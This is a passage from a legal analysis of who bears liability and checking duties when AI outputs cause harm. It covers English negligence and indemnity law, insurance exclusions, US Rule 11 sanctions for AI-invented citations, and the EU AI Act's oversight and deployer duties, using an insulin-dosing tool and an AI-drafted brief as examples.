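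So the statement closes the gap where the developer was at fault, but probably not where nobody was. A court could go further by comparing the output with what a reasonable clinician would have done. If a pharmacist would have been negligent to suggest 20 units without finding out whether the patient was eating, the hospital would be liable when its software did the same. This would give the patient the protection he had when people did the work. It would not help with the two extra units, because a careful clinician might also have chosen 22.

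The drawback is that a hospital could then be liable even though no person had done anything wrong. Sumption warned against letting the exception displace the ordinary rule that negligence depends on fault, so an English judge may prefer to leave the change to Parliament.

The statement is not binding, and Mills & Reeve point out that the taskforce's public consultation draft did not include the discussion of nondelegable duties. The statement may still carry weight, since Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026) notes that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements.

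### Getting the money back from the developer

A trust that has paid the patient can ask a court to make the developer contribute under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. The court divides the loss fairly, based on each party's responsibility. But the developer has to contribute only if it is liable for the patient's injury, which usually means proving it was negligent.

The trust may struggle to recover a contribution from the developer. Mandagere reports the taskforce's view that the developer of a scan-reading tool may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to detect. But a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the error difficult to predict. If a court extended the trust's liability to cases where nobody was careless, the trust would have to pay the patient and could not claim a contribution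 from anyone.

An indemnity avoids this problem. It is a promise in the contract to reimburse the other party for certain losses, and the parties can write it to apply whether or not the developer was negligent. Developers often ask for a cap on what they can owe.

Suppose a court orders a trust to pay a patient £1 million and finds the developer 70% responsible. Their contract caps the developer's total liability to the trust, including for contribution claims, at £100,000. The table compares that contract with some alternatives.

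| Contract and circumstances | Developer bears | Trust bears |
|---|---|---|
| No cap or indemnity | £700,000 | £300,000 |
| Cap of £100,000 | £100,000 | £900,000 |
| Full indemnity from the developer, no cap | £1,000,000 | £0 |
| Full indemnity, but the developer is insolvent | £0 | £1,000,000 |

With the cap, the trust bears 90% of the loss despite being only 30% responsible. A judge might refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap, though this is less likely if two well-advised organisations negotiated it.

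The cap doesn't bind the patient, so if he sued the developer and won, he could collect the whole £1 million from it. The developer could then recover £300,000 from the trust and would bear the other £700,000. Suing the developer instead of the trust would therefore move £600,000 of the loss from the trust to the developer, unless the trust had also promised to indemnify the developer. In practice he will usually sue the trust, because he can win by proving that the doctor, the trust or the developer was careless.

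The developer may have a similar problem with its own supplier. Many medical tools run on a general-purpose model from a larger company. The taskforce thinks that company is unlikely to owe a duty over uses it could not foresee. A&O Shearman describe the firms in between as the "squeezed middle", since they may be unable to pass on to the larger company what their customers claim from them. A start-up in that position can sign a generous indemnity without having the means to honour it.

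American hospitals could be worse off if Congress passed the RISE Act. The developer would be immune from the patient's claim, which would probably also end the hospital's right to contribution, because that right generally depends on the developer being liable to the patient. The hospital would have to rely on whatever indemnity it had negotiated.

### What the insurance covers

Most insurance policies written before hospitals used AI don't mention it. Clyde & Co call this "silent AI", meaning that the policy neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes AI-related losses. They advise insurers to address AI expressly, which could mean confirming the cover or removing it.

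Some American insurers can now use a standard form to exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. Verisk, which drafts policy wording for much of the industry, introduced these optional exclusions in January 2026. The broadest excludes bodily injury arising out of generative AI. A chatbot that writes out a recommended dose is generative AI, but an insulin tool that calculates a number from the patient's record may not be. Claims over treatment also usually fall under a hospital's malpractice policy, so the hospital has to read both policies to know whether it is covered.

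An exclusion doesn't reduce what the hospital owes the patient. A large hospital might pay the £900,000 from its own funds, but a small clinic could go bankrupt and leave him with little. NHS trusts are less exposed to commercial exclusions because a state-run scheme pools the cost of their clinical negligence claims.

### Whether the deploying firm should carry the risk

The hospital decides whether to use the tool, which tool to buy and how much time its doctors have to check the doses. Matthew Lavy, one of the taskforce's drafters, told the Law Gazette that behind the system is "someone who has decided to deploy AI". The hospital is also easier for the patient to identify than a chain of software companies, and it can usually pay damages. Hale observed in *Woodland* that large organisations now often outsource work to contractors who are much poorer and may have too little insurance, which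 describes many AI start-ups.

A better argument rests on the hospital's liability before it bought the software. If it employed a pharmacist to calculate insulin doses, it was vicariously liable for her carelessness. If it could replace her with software and leave injured patients to claim against the developer, those patients would lose a protection because of a purchase they had no say in. Sumption reasoned similarly about schools, which would have been vicariously liable for their swimming teachers before they outsourced the lessons.

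The main objection is that the hospital can't inspect the model. Rath couldn't see the fault in her brakes either, but Traynor's reasons for holding her liable apply only partly to AI. Rath could choose among mechanics and demand an indemnity. A hospital choosing between insulin tools depends heavily on the developers' test figures, and a small clinic has little hope of negotiating a higher liability cap with a large company. Making the clinic liable for the two extra units gives it a reason to choose its supplier carefully, but it doesn't enable ward staff to notice the error.

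Liability may not lead to much checking, even for errors that doctors could catch, such as the missed meal. A hospital can insure against claims instead of giving its doctors more time to check, which may be cheaper if the premium is the same either way. An insurer could charge more where doctors miss more errors, but it would need to know how many they miss, and few hospitals could provide that figure.

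## Holding the signing professional to a personal check

A hospital with a nondelegable duty may leave the checking to someone else, as long as it compensates the patient when that person is careless. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal civil case has less freedom. By signing, she certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that she has made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" and that, as far as she knows, her arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. The rule has required that inquiry since 1983, so judges had been enforcing a personal duty to verify for decades before chatbots began drafting briefs.

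The US Supreme Court treated the duty as personal in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989). A partner had signed court papers on behalf of his firm, which a trial judge penalised because part of the claim had no factual basis. The Court held that the rule allowed a penalty only against the partner. Justice Scalia reasoned that a signer cannot leave it to a trusted subordinate or another partner to make sure that a filing is sound, because by signing he assures the court that he has applied his own judgment. A 1993 amendment kept the signer's duty but reversed the holding on firms, which must now share responsibility for their lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances.

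Strictly speaking, this is a personal duty, though judges often call it nondelegable. A judge can also penalise a lawyer for breaching it even if the false citation harmed nobody, whereas a patient who sues for negligence must prove that the negligence caused harm.

### What judges have required of signers

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), New York lawyers filed court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer who did the research with ChatGPT was not admitted to the federal court hearing the case, so a colleague signed for him without looking up any of the cases. Judge Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. According to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, the judge found bad faith because both lawyers had consciously avoided the truth and made misleading statements to the court.

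*Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025) is a cleaner test of the signer's duty because the lawyers admitted the mistake within days. Thomson recounts in *The Partner Who Signed the Brief* that a Wyoming family sued over a hoverboard that exploded in their home. A lawyer at Morgan & Morgan, a large injury firm, asked the firm's AI tool to add case law to a motion. Eight of the nine cases in the motion did not exist. His supervisor and the local counsel (a lawyer licensed in the state who files alongside out-of-state colleagues) had signed the motion, apparently without reading it.

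The two signers told the court that they had not drafted the motion. Judge Rankin answered that "blind reliance on another attorney" can itself violate Rule 11, and fined them $1,000 each. He fined the drafter $3,000 and revoked his permission to appear in the case. Even a quick read would have raised doubts about the invented citations. The judge noted that they looked odd because they lacked page references and some lacked full dates.

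English courts reach a similar result through lawyers' professional duties to the court. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court considered two cases together. In one, a barrister for a homeless man had cited five cases that did not exist, and an earlier judge had ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his own client, and 18 of the 45 citations were to cases that did not exist. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, whether they used the AI themselves or relied on someone who did. It referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that serious cases could lead to contempt proceedings. It also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers that issuing guidance would not be enough.

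In July 2026 a California appeals court considered whether a lawyer could leave the checking of AI output to a paralegal. As Reason reported, the lawyer in *Del Biaggio v. Bansen* had used AI to add quotations to a brief during breaks in another trial. He asked his paralegal to verify them, but she thought he had already done so, and the filed brief contained fictitious quotations. The court held that his plan would have been inappropriate even if it had worked, because the state bar's guidance requires a lawyer to review AI output before filing. It ordered him to pay $1,500.

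The opinion leaves some doubt about how much the signer must review himself. The guidance requires review by "a lawyer", so a colleague's review might be enough, and the court pointed out that the signer had not planned for any other lawyer to review the work. But it also said that he was obliged to review the principal authorities personally. For the AI-drafted brief with thirty citations, the sensible reading is that the lawyer who signs must read the cases her argument depends on, while another lawyer may read the rest. A paralegal can still confirm that all thirty exist, but deciding whether a case supports the argument takes legal judgment.

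### Dividing the blame between signers and firms

Several lawyers often sign the same filing. In *Lexos Media IP v. Overstock.com*, five lawyers signed filings that contained invented authority. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five had violated Rule 11. It sanctioned four of them in proportion to their roles and released the fifth from further sanctions.

Two Delaware courts divided the blame in late 2026. One case began in January, when a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger filed a brief containing invented quotations and legal propositions. After his opponents pointed this out, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Will (2026), a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, ordered him and the firm to show why she should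 not sanction them. She wrote that he could not meet his duty under the court's version of Rule 11 by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

In November, Judge Will of the Delaware Chancery Court ordered a Richards Layton & Finger lawyer to pay $2,500 but did not penalise his firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026), an incident register that quotes Law360's report. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* gives her reasons. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed training in AI ethics. Will treated these safeguards as exceptional circumstances. The lawyer, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, had given the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities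 or rechecking the citations after their review.

A hospital with a nondelegable duty could not escape liability to a patient by pointing to its training programme. Sparing the law firm has some value because it gives other firms a reason to write policies and train their staff. But it rewards a firm for having a policy whether or not anybody opens the cases. Here, one of the people who presumably knew the policy best did not follow it. A firm would have a better claim to leniency if its system had blocked the filing until a lawyer recorded that they had checked the final draft.

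The other Delaware case was in federal court. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a magistrate judge found three lawyers in breach of professional conduct rules over AI-invented authorities in a 2025 brief, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. The third was local counsel, and unlike the local counsel in *Wadsworth*, he did not have to pay. He said that he had received the filing at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. His candour makes the leniency understandable, but a late draft is a poor excuse, because he could have refused to sign or asked for more time. If courts regularly accept it, a local counsel's signature will add little protection.

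### Whether the duty has produced checking

Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* is the usual evidence. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, plus some in which the use of AI was alleged but unconfirmed. Vaquill AI analysed the database on 12 October 2026, when it held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American cases (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Rule 11 binds both groups, but only the lawyers risk losing a licence to practise.

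The American cases involving lawyers rose quickly:

| Year | American cases involving lawyers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to early October | 361 |

The worldwide quarterly total for all filers has started to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth by late November. The recent figures may still rise. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 logged for the fourth quarter, so Charlotin is apparently still adding older decisions. Decisions also come months after the filings they concern.

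British cases have continued since the warning in *Ayinde*. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached a hundred suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 25 court cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a fake ruling generated by an AI system.

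These numbers could rise even if lawyers were checking more carefully, so they are weaker evidence against the personal duty than they look. One reason is that far more lawyers now use AI. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 54% of lawyers at private American firms used generative AI at work. Hicks cites another in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms over the summer, used it in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

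Judges and opponents have also learned to look for invented cases. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) doubts that this explains much of the increase. Charlotin's count rose from 149 to 690 in about six months of 2025, and the article asks why better detection had not also turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But hardly anyone rereads the briefs in a closed case, so invented citations from those years will mostly stay hidden.

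A hypothetical example shows how far the count can mislead. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-drafted briefs in one year, 4% of them (400) contain an invented case, and courts notice a tenth of those. The database gains 40 entries. Two years later, lawyers file 100,000 such briefs. Better checking has cut the share with an invented case to 1% (1,000 briefs), but courts now notice 40% of those, so the database gains 400 entries. The annual count has risen tenfold, although the share of briefs with an invented case has fallen by three-quarters.

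Nobody knows how many filings are drafted with AI. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, other than debt collection, filed in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties this year. That gives some idea of the scale, but signs of AI in a filing don't show whether anybody checked it. The recent fall in Charlotin's count doesn't prove that lawyers have become more careful either, because better models and tools would reduce the number of invented cases even if nobody checked.

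In several cases, the lawyers explained that somebody did check, but not the text that reached the court. The California paralegal had verified every source in a draft before the lawyer added the invented quotations. The Delaware lawyer did not recheck his brief after his colleagues' review. A check is little use if the text changes afterwards, and an AI tool can rewrite a paragraph in seconds.

A third lawyer, in the Pennsylvania case *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations*, had checked his citations with another AI tool and argued that the judge's standing order did not clearly require a human to verify them. The judge, quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* (2026), had already fined him $2,500 for invented cases and now fined him $5,000. A second tool can be a useful filter if it looks citations up in a real database, but it may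 also invent things. A 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools, though newer versions are probably better.

So the duty led some of these lawyers to arrange a check, although none read the cases as it required. The group is also unrepresentative, because a lawyer who reads all thirty cases and corrects the brief never appears in the database.

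### Whether larger penalties would help

Rodriguez argues that Rule 11 has failed to deter lawyers from filing invented authorities because judges apply it inconsistently, the fines are small, and lawyers save money by not checking. The fines he found on individual lawyers ranged from $250 to $7,500. Vaquill AI's figures support him on the size of the penalties. Only 158 of its 587 American entries involving lawyers recorded a sum of money. Those sums, which include awards of the other side's legal fees, had a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000.

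A rough calculation shows why such fines might not change lawyers' behavior much. If the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, spending two and a half hours checking the thirty citations costs $750. If she cared only about avoiding a $3,000 fine, the check would be worthwhile only if skipping it carried at least a 25% chance of that fine. If one unchecked brief in twenty contains an invented case and the court always notices, the fine would have to be at least $15,000 to make checking worthwhile.

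Most lawyers care about more than the fine. They may lose the client, a judge may refer them to the bar, and anyone who searches for their name will find the ruling. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. For a lawyer with a busy appeals practice, the suspension would cost far more than the fine.

Rodriguez proposes four changes to the rule. The first would define a reasonable inquiry into AI output, which could settle whether a check by a paralegal or a second AI tool is ever enough.

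The second concerns cases in which the judge raises the question of sanctions herself. Some courts require proof of bad faith in these cases, so a lawyer who was merely careless escapes sanctions. In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), a New York judge declined to sanction a lawyer who had cited three invented cases without checking them, because he had not acted in bad faith. Judge Rankin, however, fined the *Wadsworth* signers only for failing to make a reasonable inquiry. Rodriguez would drop the bad-faith requirement.

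The third would remove the "safe harbour" for invented authorities. An opponent who wants a penalty must now first give the filer 21 days to withdraw the paper. A lawyer can therefore file unchecked citations, let the other side find the false ones at its own expense, and avoid a penalty by withdrawing the paper, unless the judge steps in. The fourth would give judges more power to order compensation for the opponent's work. When a judge acts on her own initiative, Rule 11 currently lets her order a payment to the court but not to the other side.

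The change to the safe harbour is the strongest proposal, because the present rule encourages lawyers to leave the checking to their opponents. The rule's 21-day period may also encourage lawyers to withdraw errors promptly, but they would still have a reason to do so without it, because judges already reward candour in other ways. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

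Other scholars doubt that sanctions alone are enough. Rodriguez describes a 2024 article by Jessica Gunder, who pointed to the rule's procedural hurdles and predicted that courts would punish only lawyers who knew their statements were false or ignored obvious facts. That prediction was too pessimistic, because many judges have since sanctioned lawyers for unintentional errors. Raymond Brescia expects sanctions to have "some deterrent effect" but would add rules that apply before filing, such as a duty to disclose the use of AI. Disclosure was more useful when few lawyers used AI. If nearly every brief carries the same notice, the judge can't tell which ones to examine. Requiring a link to each cited decision would be more effective, because someone would have to find the decision first.

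Heavier fines also have less effect on a lawyer who honestly believes that somebody else has done the check, as the lawyer in *Del Biaggio* did, but they might still lead his firm to adopt a procedure that prevents the misunderstanding. That is a reason to penalise firms more often and counts against the leniency that Will showed to Richards, Layton & Finger.

### Why court filings suit a personal duty

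A court citation is unusually easy to verify because it refers to a public record, so the lawyer can find out in about a minute whether the case exists. The opponent has a strong motive to look for mistakes, and the judge and her clerks read the brief too. But the opponent's motive helps catch only errors that hurt the opponent, as the four possible mistakes in the AI-drafted brief show.

| Error in the brief | What the lawyer needs to find it | Would the opponent report it? |
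|---|---|---|
| A case that does not exist | A free online lookup | Very likely |
| A real case that does not support the point | A careful reading of the decision | Likely, if the point matters |
| A case that a later court has overturned | A citator | Likely |
| A needless concession | Knowledge of the client and the case | No, because it helps the opponent |

Something close to the needless concession happened in a Delaware patent case. Choe-Groves (2026), in *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, describes how a lawyer used an AI tool to draft a brief about the meaning of terms in his client's patent. While editing, he jumped between sections and missed a page that proposed a meaning different from his client's position. The brief cited no invented cases, so a citation check would have found nothing wrong. The other side responded to the mistaken argument. The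 lawyer discovered the error himself and told them, and Judge Choe-Groves warned him but imposed no sanction.

Opponents also miss errors that they have an incentive to report. In a 2025 case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania noticed false citations in a motion and was drafting an order about them, but waited to see whether the other side would file false citations too. The other side filed none, but it flagged only one non-existent quotation. In a Mississippi case described by FindLaw, lawyers for both sides signed filings that cited non-existent cases.

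Scientific papers are a useful comparison because their citations are about as easy to look up as a lawyer's, but no opponent has an interest in discrediting them. Zhao and colleagues conservatively estimate that 2025 papers contain 146,932 invented citations, and journals removed few of those that the researchers followed to publication. Nobody has measured what share of invented citations gets past the courts, so the two settings can't be compared exactly. But the scientific figures show that people may skip even an easy check if nobody has a strong reason to make it.

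Much legal work has no opponent either. A client who receives an AI-drafted letter of advice will probably rely on it without checking the cases, and a mistake may surface only if a dispute arises years later. The doctor who accepts 20 units of insulin is in a still weaker position, because she has no public record of correct doses to consult, and if the patient's blood sugar falls, the staff may blame his illness. A hospital that makes her sign for every dose adopts the signature requirement of Rule 11, but has no equivalent of the people who read a brief after the lawyer signs it.

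The hospital could supply some of what is missing. It could have a pharmacist work out a random sample of doses from the same records, without seeing the tool's suggestions, and compare the results. It could ensure the pharmacist gains nothing by agreeing with the doctor. It could also act when a doctor skips a check, even if the patient is not harmed, as judges do when lawyers skip theirs.

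## Reading the EU AI Act's division of checking duties

Rule 11 makes one named person answer for a court filing, whereas the EU AI Act gives separate duties to the developer and the deploying firm. Regulators can enforce these duties even if no output has harmed anybody. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026, before its main checking duties started to apply. The law firm Osborne Clarke marks the changes in its consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

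Most of these duties cover only the two groups of AI systems that Article 6 classes as high-risk. The first is products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, and AI safety components of those products, if the product needs an assessment by an outside body. The second is systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, scoring credit and assisting judges.

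A developer can't take an Annex III system out of the high-risk group just by adding a human reviewer. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), only the system's intended purpose matters. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do minor or preparatory work, and a person's role can help show the work is preparatory. The FDA takes nearly the opposite approach, since a professional's ability to review a recommendation independently can help exempt software from its device rules.

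### What the developer must do

Article 9 requires the developer first to remove or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible, then to add controls for what remains, and then to give deploying firms information and, where appropriate, training. So a developer that could make the insulin tool prompt for meal information can't simply warn doctors that the tool ignores meals. The developer must also consider foreseeable misuse, which arguably includes doctors accepting doses without reading them. Before selling the tool, the developer must test it against measures and thresholds set in advance.

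Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the accuracy the developer found in testing, any known circumstances that could reduce it, and foreseeable risks to health. When appropriate, the instructions must also state how the system performs for particular groups, such as patients with weak kidneys.

Article 15 requires a system to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout its life, but the Act sets no minimum figure. A developer whose tool gets 95% of doses right could comply if it persuaded the assessor that 95% was appropriate, though that would be hard to argue for a tool that doses insulin.

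Article 17 requires the developer to have a written quality management system. This must include procedures for testing, monitoring the product after sale and reporting serious incidents, and set out the responsibilities of managers and staff. If the developer has reason to think that its system breaks the rules, Article 20 requires it to act immediately and inform deploying firms. The American RISE Act, by contrast, would give a developer 30 days to update its documents.

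Article 14, on human oversight, is mainly a rule about design. The developer must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The developer must also supply it in a way that enables the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely.

The overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 describes as automatically relying or over-relying on an output. The article singles out systems that make recommendations for people to decide on, as the insulin tool does. But awareness is a modest goal that a slide in a training course might achieve. A screen that, before showing a dose, asked the doctor whether the patient had eaten would probably prevent more errors.

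### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by comparing faces with a database. The deploying firm may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified the match.

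This is a real output check, and the word "separately" matters. Suppose a system produces 100 false matches and each reviewer would reject 60 of them. One reviewer lets 40 through. If the second reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, 16 get past both (40% of 40). If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and tends to follow it, the number could be close to 40.

The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if requiring two reviewers is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are among the uses in which a false match can do a person most harm. For searches of recorded footage, Article 26 still bars the police from making a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely on" the output, but it doesn't specify what else they must consider.

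### What the deploying firm must do

A hospital that uses a high-risk tool has its own duties under Article 26. It must take measures to ensure that staff follow the developer's instructions, and must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor how the tool performs and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the tool and tell the developer and the regulator without undue delay.

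The hospital must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. A patient's lawyer might argue that a record that omits the patient's meals fails this test. The hospital would answer that the duty concerns the kind of data it feeds the tool, not one nurse's missing entry.

These duties supply most of what a professional needs to take over a developer's duty, as the table shows.

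| What the professional needs | Where the Act provides for it | Who must supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Enough knowledge to recognise a wrong output | Article 26: competence and training | Deploying firm |
| Information about how the system fails | Article 13: accuracy, limits and known risks | Developer |
| A view of what the output rests on | Articles 13 and 14: help in interpreting the output | Developer |
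| Time to check | Nothing express; perhaps "necessary support" in Article 26 | Deploying firm |
| Power to refuse | Article 14: ability to override; Article 26: authority | Both |

Article 26 does not list time among the things a hospital must give the doctors who check a tool's outputs. It leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the developer has specified. The developer could specify that a doctor needs at least a minute to check each dose, and the hospital would then have to staff the ward accordingly. But this would make the tool more expensive to use than a competitor's, so the developer has little reason to do it.

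### How a deploying firm becomes the developer

Article 25 gives a deploying firm the developer's duties in three situations. In the first, a hospital puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. In the second, it substantially modifies such a system, for instance by retraining the insulin tool on its own patients' data in a way the original assessment did not foresee. In the third, a firm changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, for example by setting up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants.

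The original developer then stops being responsible for that system under the Act. It must still help the new developer, and under the amended article this help includes technical documents, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the original developer owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A firm that ignores such a restriction therefore takes on duties to test and document a model it may know very little about.

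Giving the developer's duties to a hospital that retrains a tool is a sensible way to discourage casual changes, but it works less well when other hospitals build their own tools. MDCG (2025), guidance from a committee of national device regulators, lists devices that a hospital makes and uses in-house under the EU's device rules as not high-risk. A hospital that buys an insulin tool and retrains it could therefore take on all the developer's duties, while one that builds its own might have none of the Act's high-risk duties. The device rules still set conditions for in-house tools, but a wrong dose is about as dangerous to the patient in either hospital.

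### What the EU changed in 2026

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Its stated reason is that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. This reason is fair, since a duty to achieve "appropriate" accuracy is hard to follow without a standard. The delay means that no hospital will have to staff the oversight of an insulin tool under this Act for well over a year and a half.

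A developer that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the duties start can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. According to the European Commission, systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. For other systems, the rule gives developers a reason to launch early and describe later updates as minor. Whether the Act applies to the insulin tool at all could depend on whether the update that added two units of insulin for patients with weak kidneys counts as a significant change.

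The EU also softened Article 4, on AI literacy, which applies to developers and deploying firms whether or not their systems are high-risk. They previously had to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff. They must now take measures to support the development of staff literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The EU said the stricter version was a burden, especially for small companies.

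A law firm that runs a useful course on AI research tools now probably complies, even if one of its lawyers learns nothing from it. Article 26 still requires whoever oversees a high-risk system to have the necessary competence, but for other tools the Act no longer requires firms to aim for any level of skill.

### The three examples under the Act

**The insulin tool is probably high-risk.** Under the EU's device rules, software that informs treatment decisions usually falls in class IIa or higher, and MDCG's guidance treats those classes as high-risk because an outside body must assess them. Osborne Clarke points out in a note on the draft guidelines that proposed changes to the device rules could alter which software needs that assessment. The Commission can limit some of the developer's duties where device law already gives equal protection, and has until 2 August 2027 to decide which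 ones. It cannot use this power to limit the hospital's duties under Article 26.

Article 26 requires deploying firms to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but only for the uses listed in Annex III. Dosing tools are not among those uses, so the article does not require the firm to tell the patient that a tool suggested his dose.

**The AI-drafted brief is outside the high-risk rules.** Annex III covers tools that assist judges or are used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, but not a lawyer's own research and drafting. If the judge used the same kind of tool to research the motion, her court would have to assign a competent person to oversee it. The lawyer's firm has only the softened literacy duty under the Act, although the lawyer still owes professional duties to the court.

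**The public chatbot is harder to classify.** Annex III does not list advice on whether to combine two medicines. A chatbot its developer sells specifically for checking drug interactions might be a medical device, but one sold for general use probably isn't.

The Commission's draft guidelines could also make general-purpose tools high-risk. DLA Piper (2026) reports that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot are automatically high-risk because customers can use them for anything. Under the draft, a system counts as high-risk if its developer presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes them. Hogan Lovells calls this a very significant expansion that could cover both developers and deploying firms.

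This reading would produce some odd results. A chatbot could become high-risk because employers might use it to sort CVs, and its developer would then have to manage risks to health as well. That might help the woman who takes lithium, but only by accident. If the developer carefully excluded every Annex III use, the high-risk duties would not apply, even though her question about ibuprofen would be just as dangerous. A legal drafting tool could also become high-risk if its developer sold it to the whole legal profession without excluding courts. The guidelines are not binding, and a court may well reject such a broad reading.

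Article 50 has already applied to public chatbots since 2 August 2026, and it requires developers to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026) states that the purpose is to reduce deception and manipulation. The woman already knows that she is talking to a chatbot, but she also needs to know that it is wrong about ibuprofen.

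### Nobody has to check each dose

Except for biometric identification, the high-risk rules don't require anyone to examine each output before acting on it. The developer must make checking possible, and the hospital must assign someone able to do it. The developer's instructions could require a check of every dose, and the hospital would then have to take measures to follow them. Without such an instruction, a hospital might comply by having a pharmacist review a sample of doses every week. That could be a good test of the system, but it wouldn't check tonight's 20-unit dose before the patient receives it.

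The overseer has no personal duty under these articles either. Article 14 describes what she must be able to do, and Article 26 sets out what sort of person the hospital must choose. If she approves every dose without reading it, the regulator's case is against the hospital. The exception is a professional who works for herself, such as a doctor in sole practice. If she used the tool, she would have to meet Article 26 herself, because the Act's definition of a deployer includes individuals.

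The end user has no duty, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. This seems right for the woman with the lithium, who has no practical way to oversee a chatbot. But it means nobody has a duty under the Act to check the answer she receives.

One argument for leaving verification to other law is that a doctor already owes her patient reasonable care. Another is that a duty to check every output would be absurd for systems that make thousands of decisions an hour, but a rule limited to outputs that could seriously injure one identifiable person would avoid that problem. The EU accepted this principle for biometric matches, and a wrong insulin dose can be at least as harmful as a false match.

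### Fines

Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of the main developer and deployer duties, including those in Article 26. The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower for small ones, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €60,000. Each country decides how far its public bodies can be fined, so some public hospitals may face no fine.

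Compliance advice sometimes describes these duties in the language of tort law. The *EU AI Act operator obligations 2026 compliance guide* (2026), from the anonymous website Agent Liability EU, states that a deploying firm cannot delegate its Article 26 duties by contract. This is right in that a regulator can still pursue a hospital whose supplier promised to handle oversight. But breaching a nondelegable duty in tort leads to compensation for the patient, whereas a fine under the Act goes to the state.

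### The new Product Liability Directive

An injured patient in the EU can claim compensation under the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disputed whether that directive covers software. The new directive expressly covers software, unlike English law as the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce interprets it.

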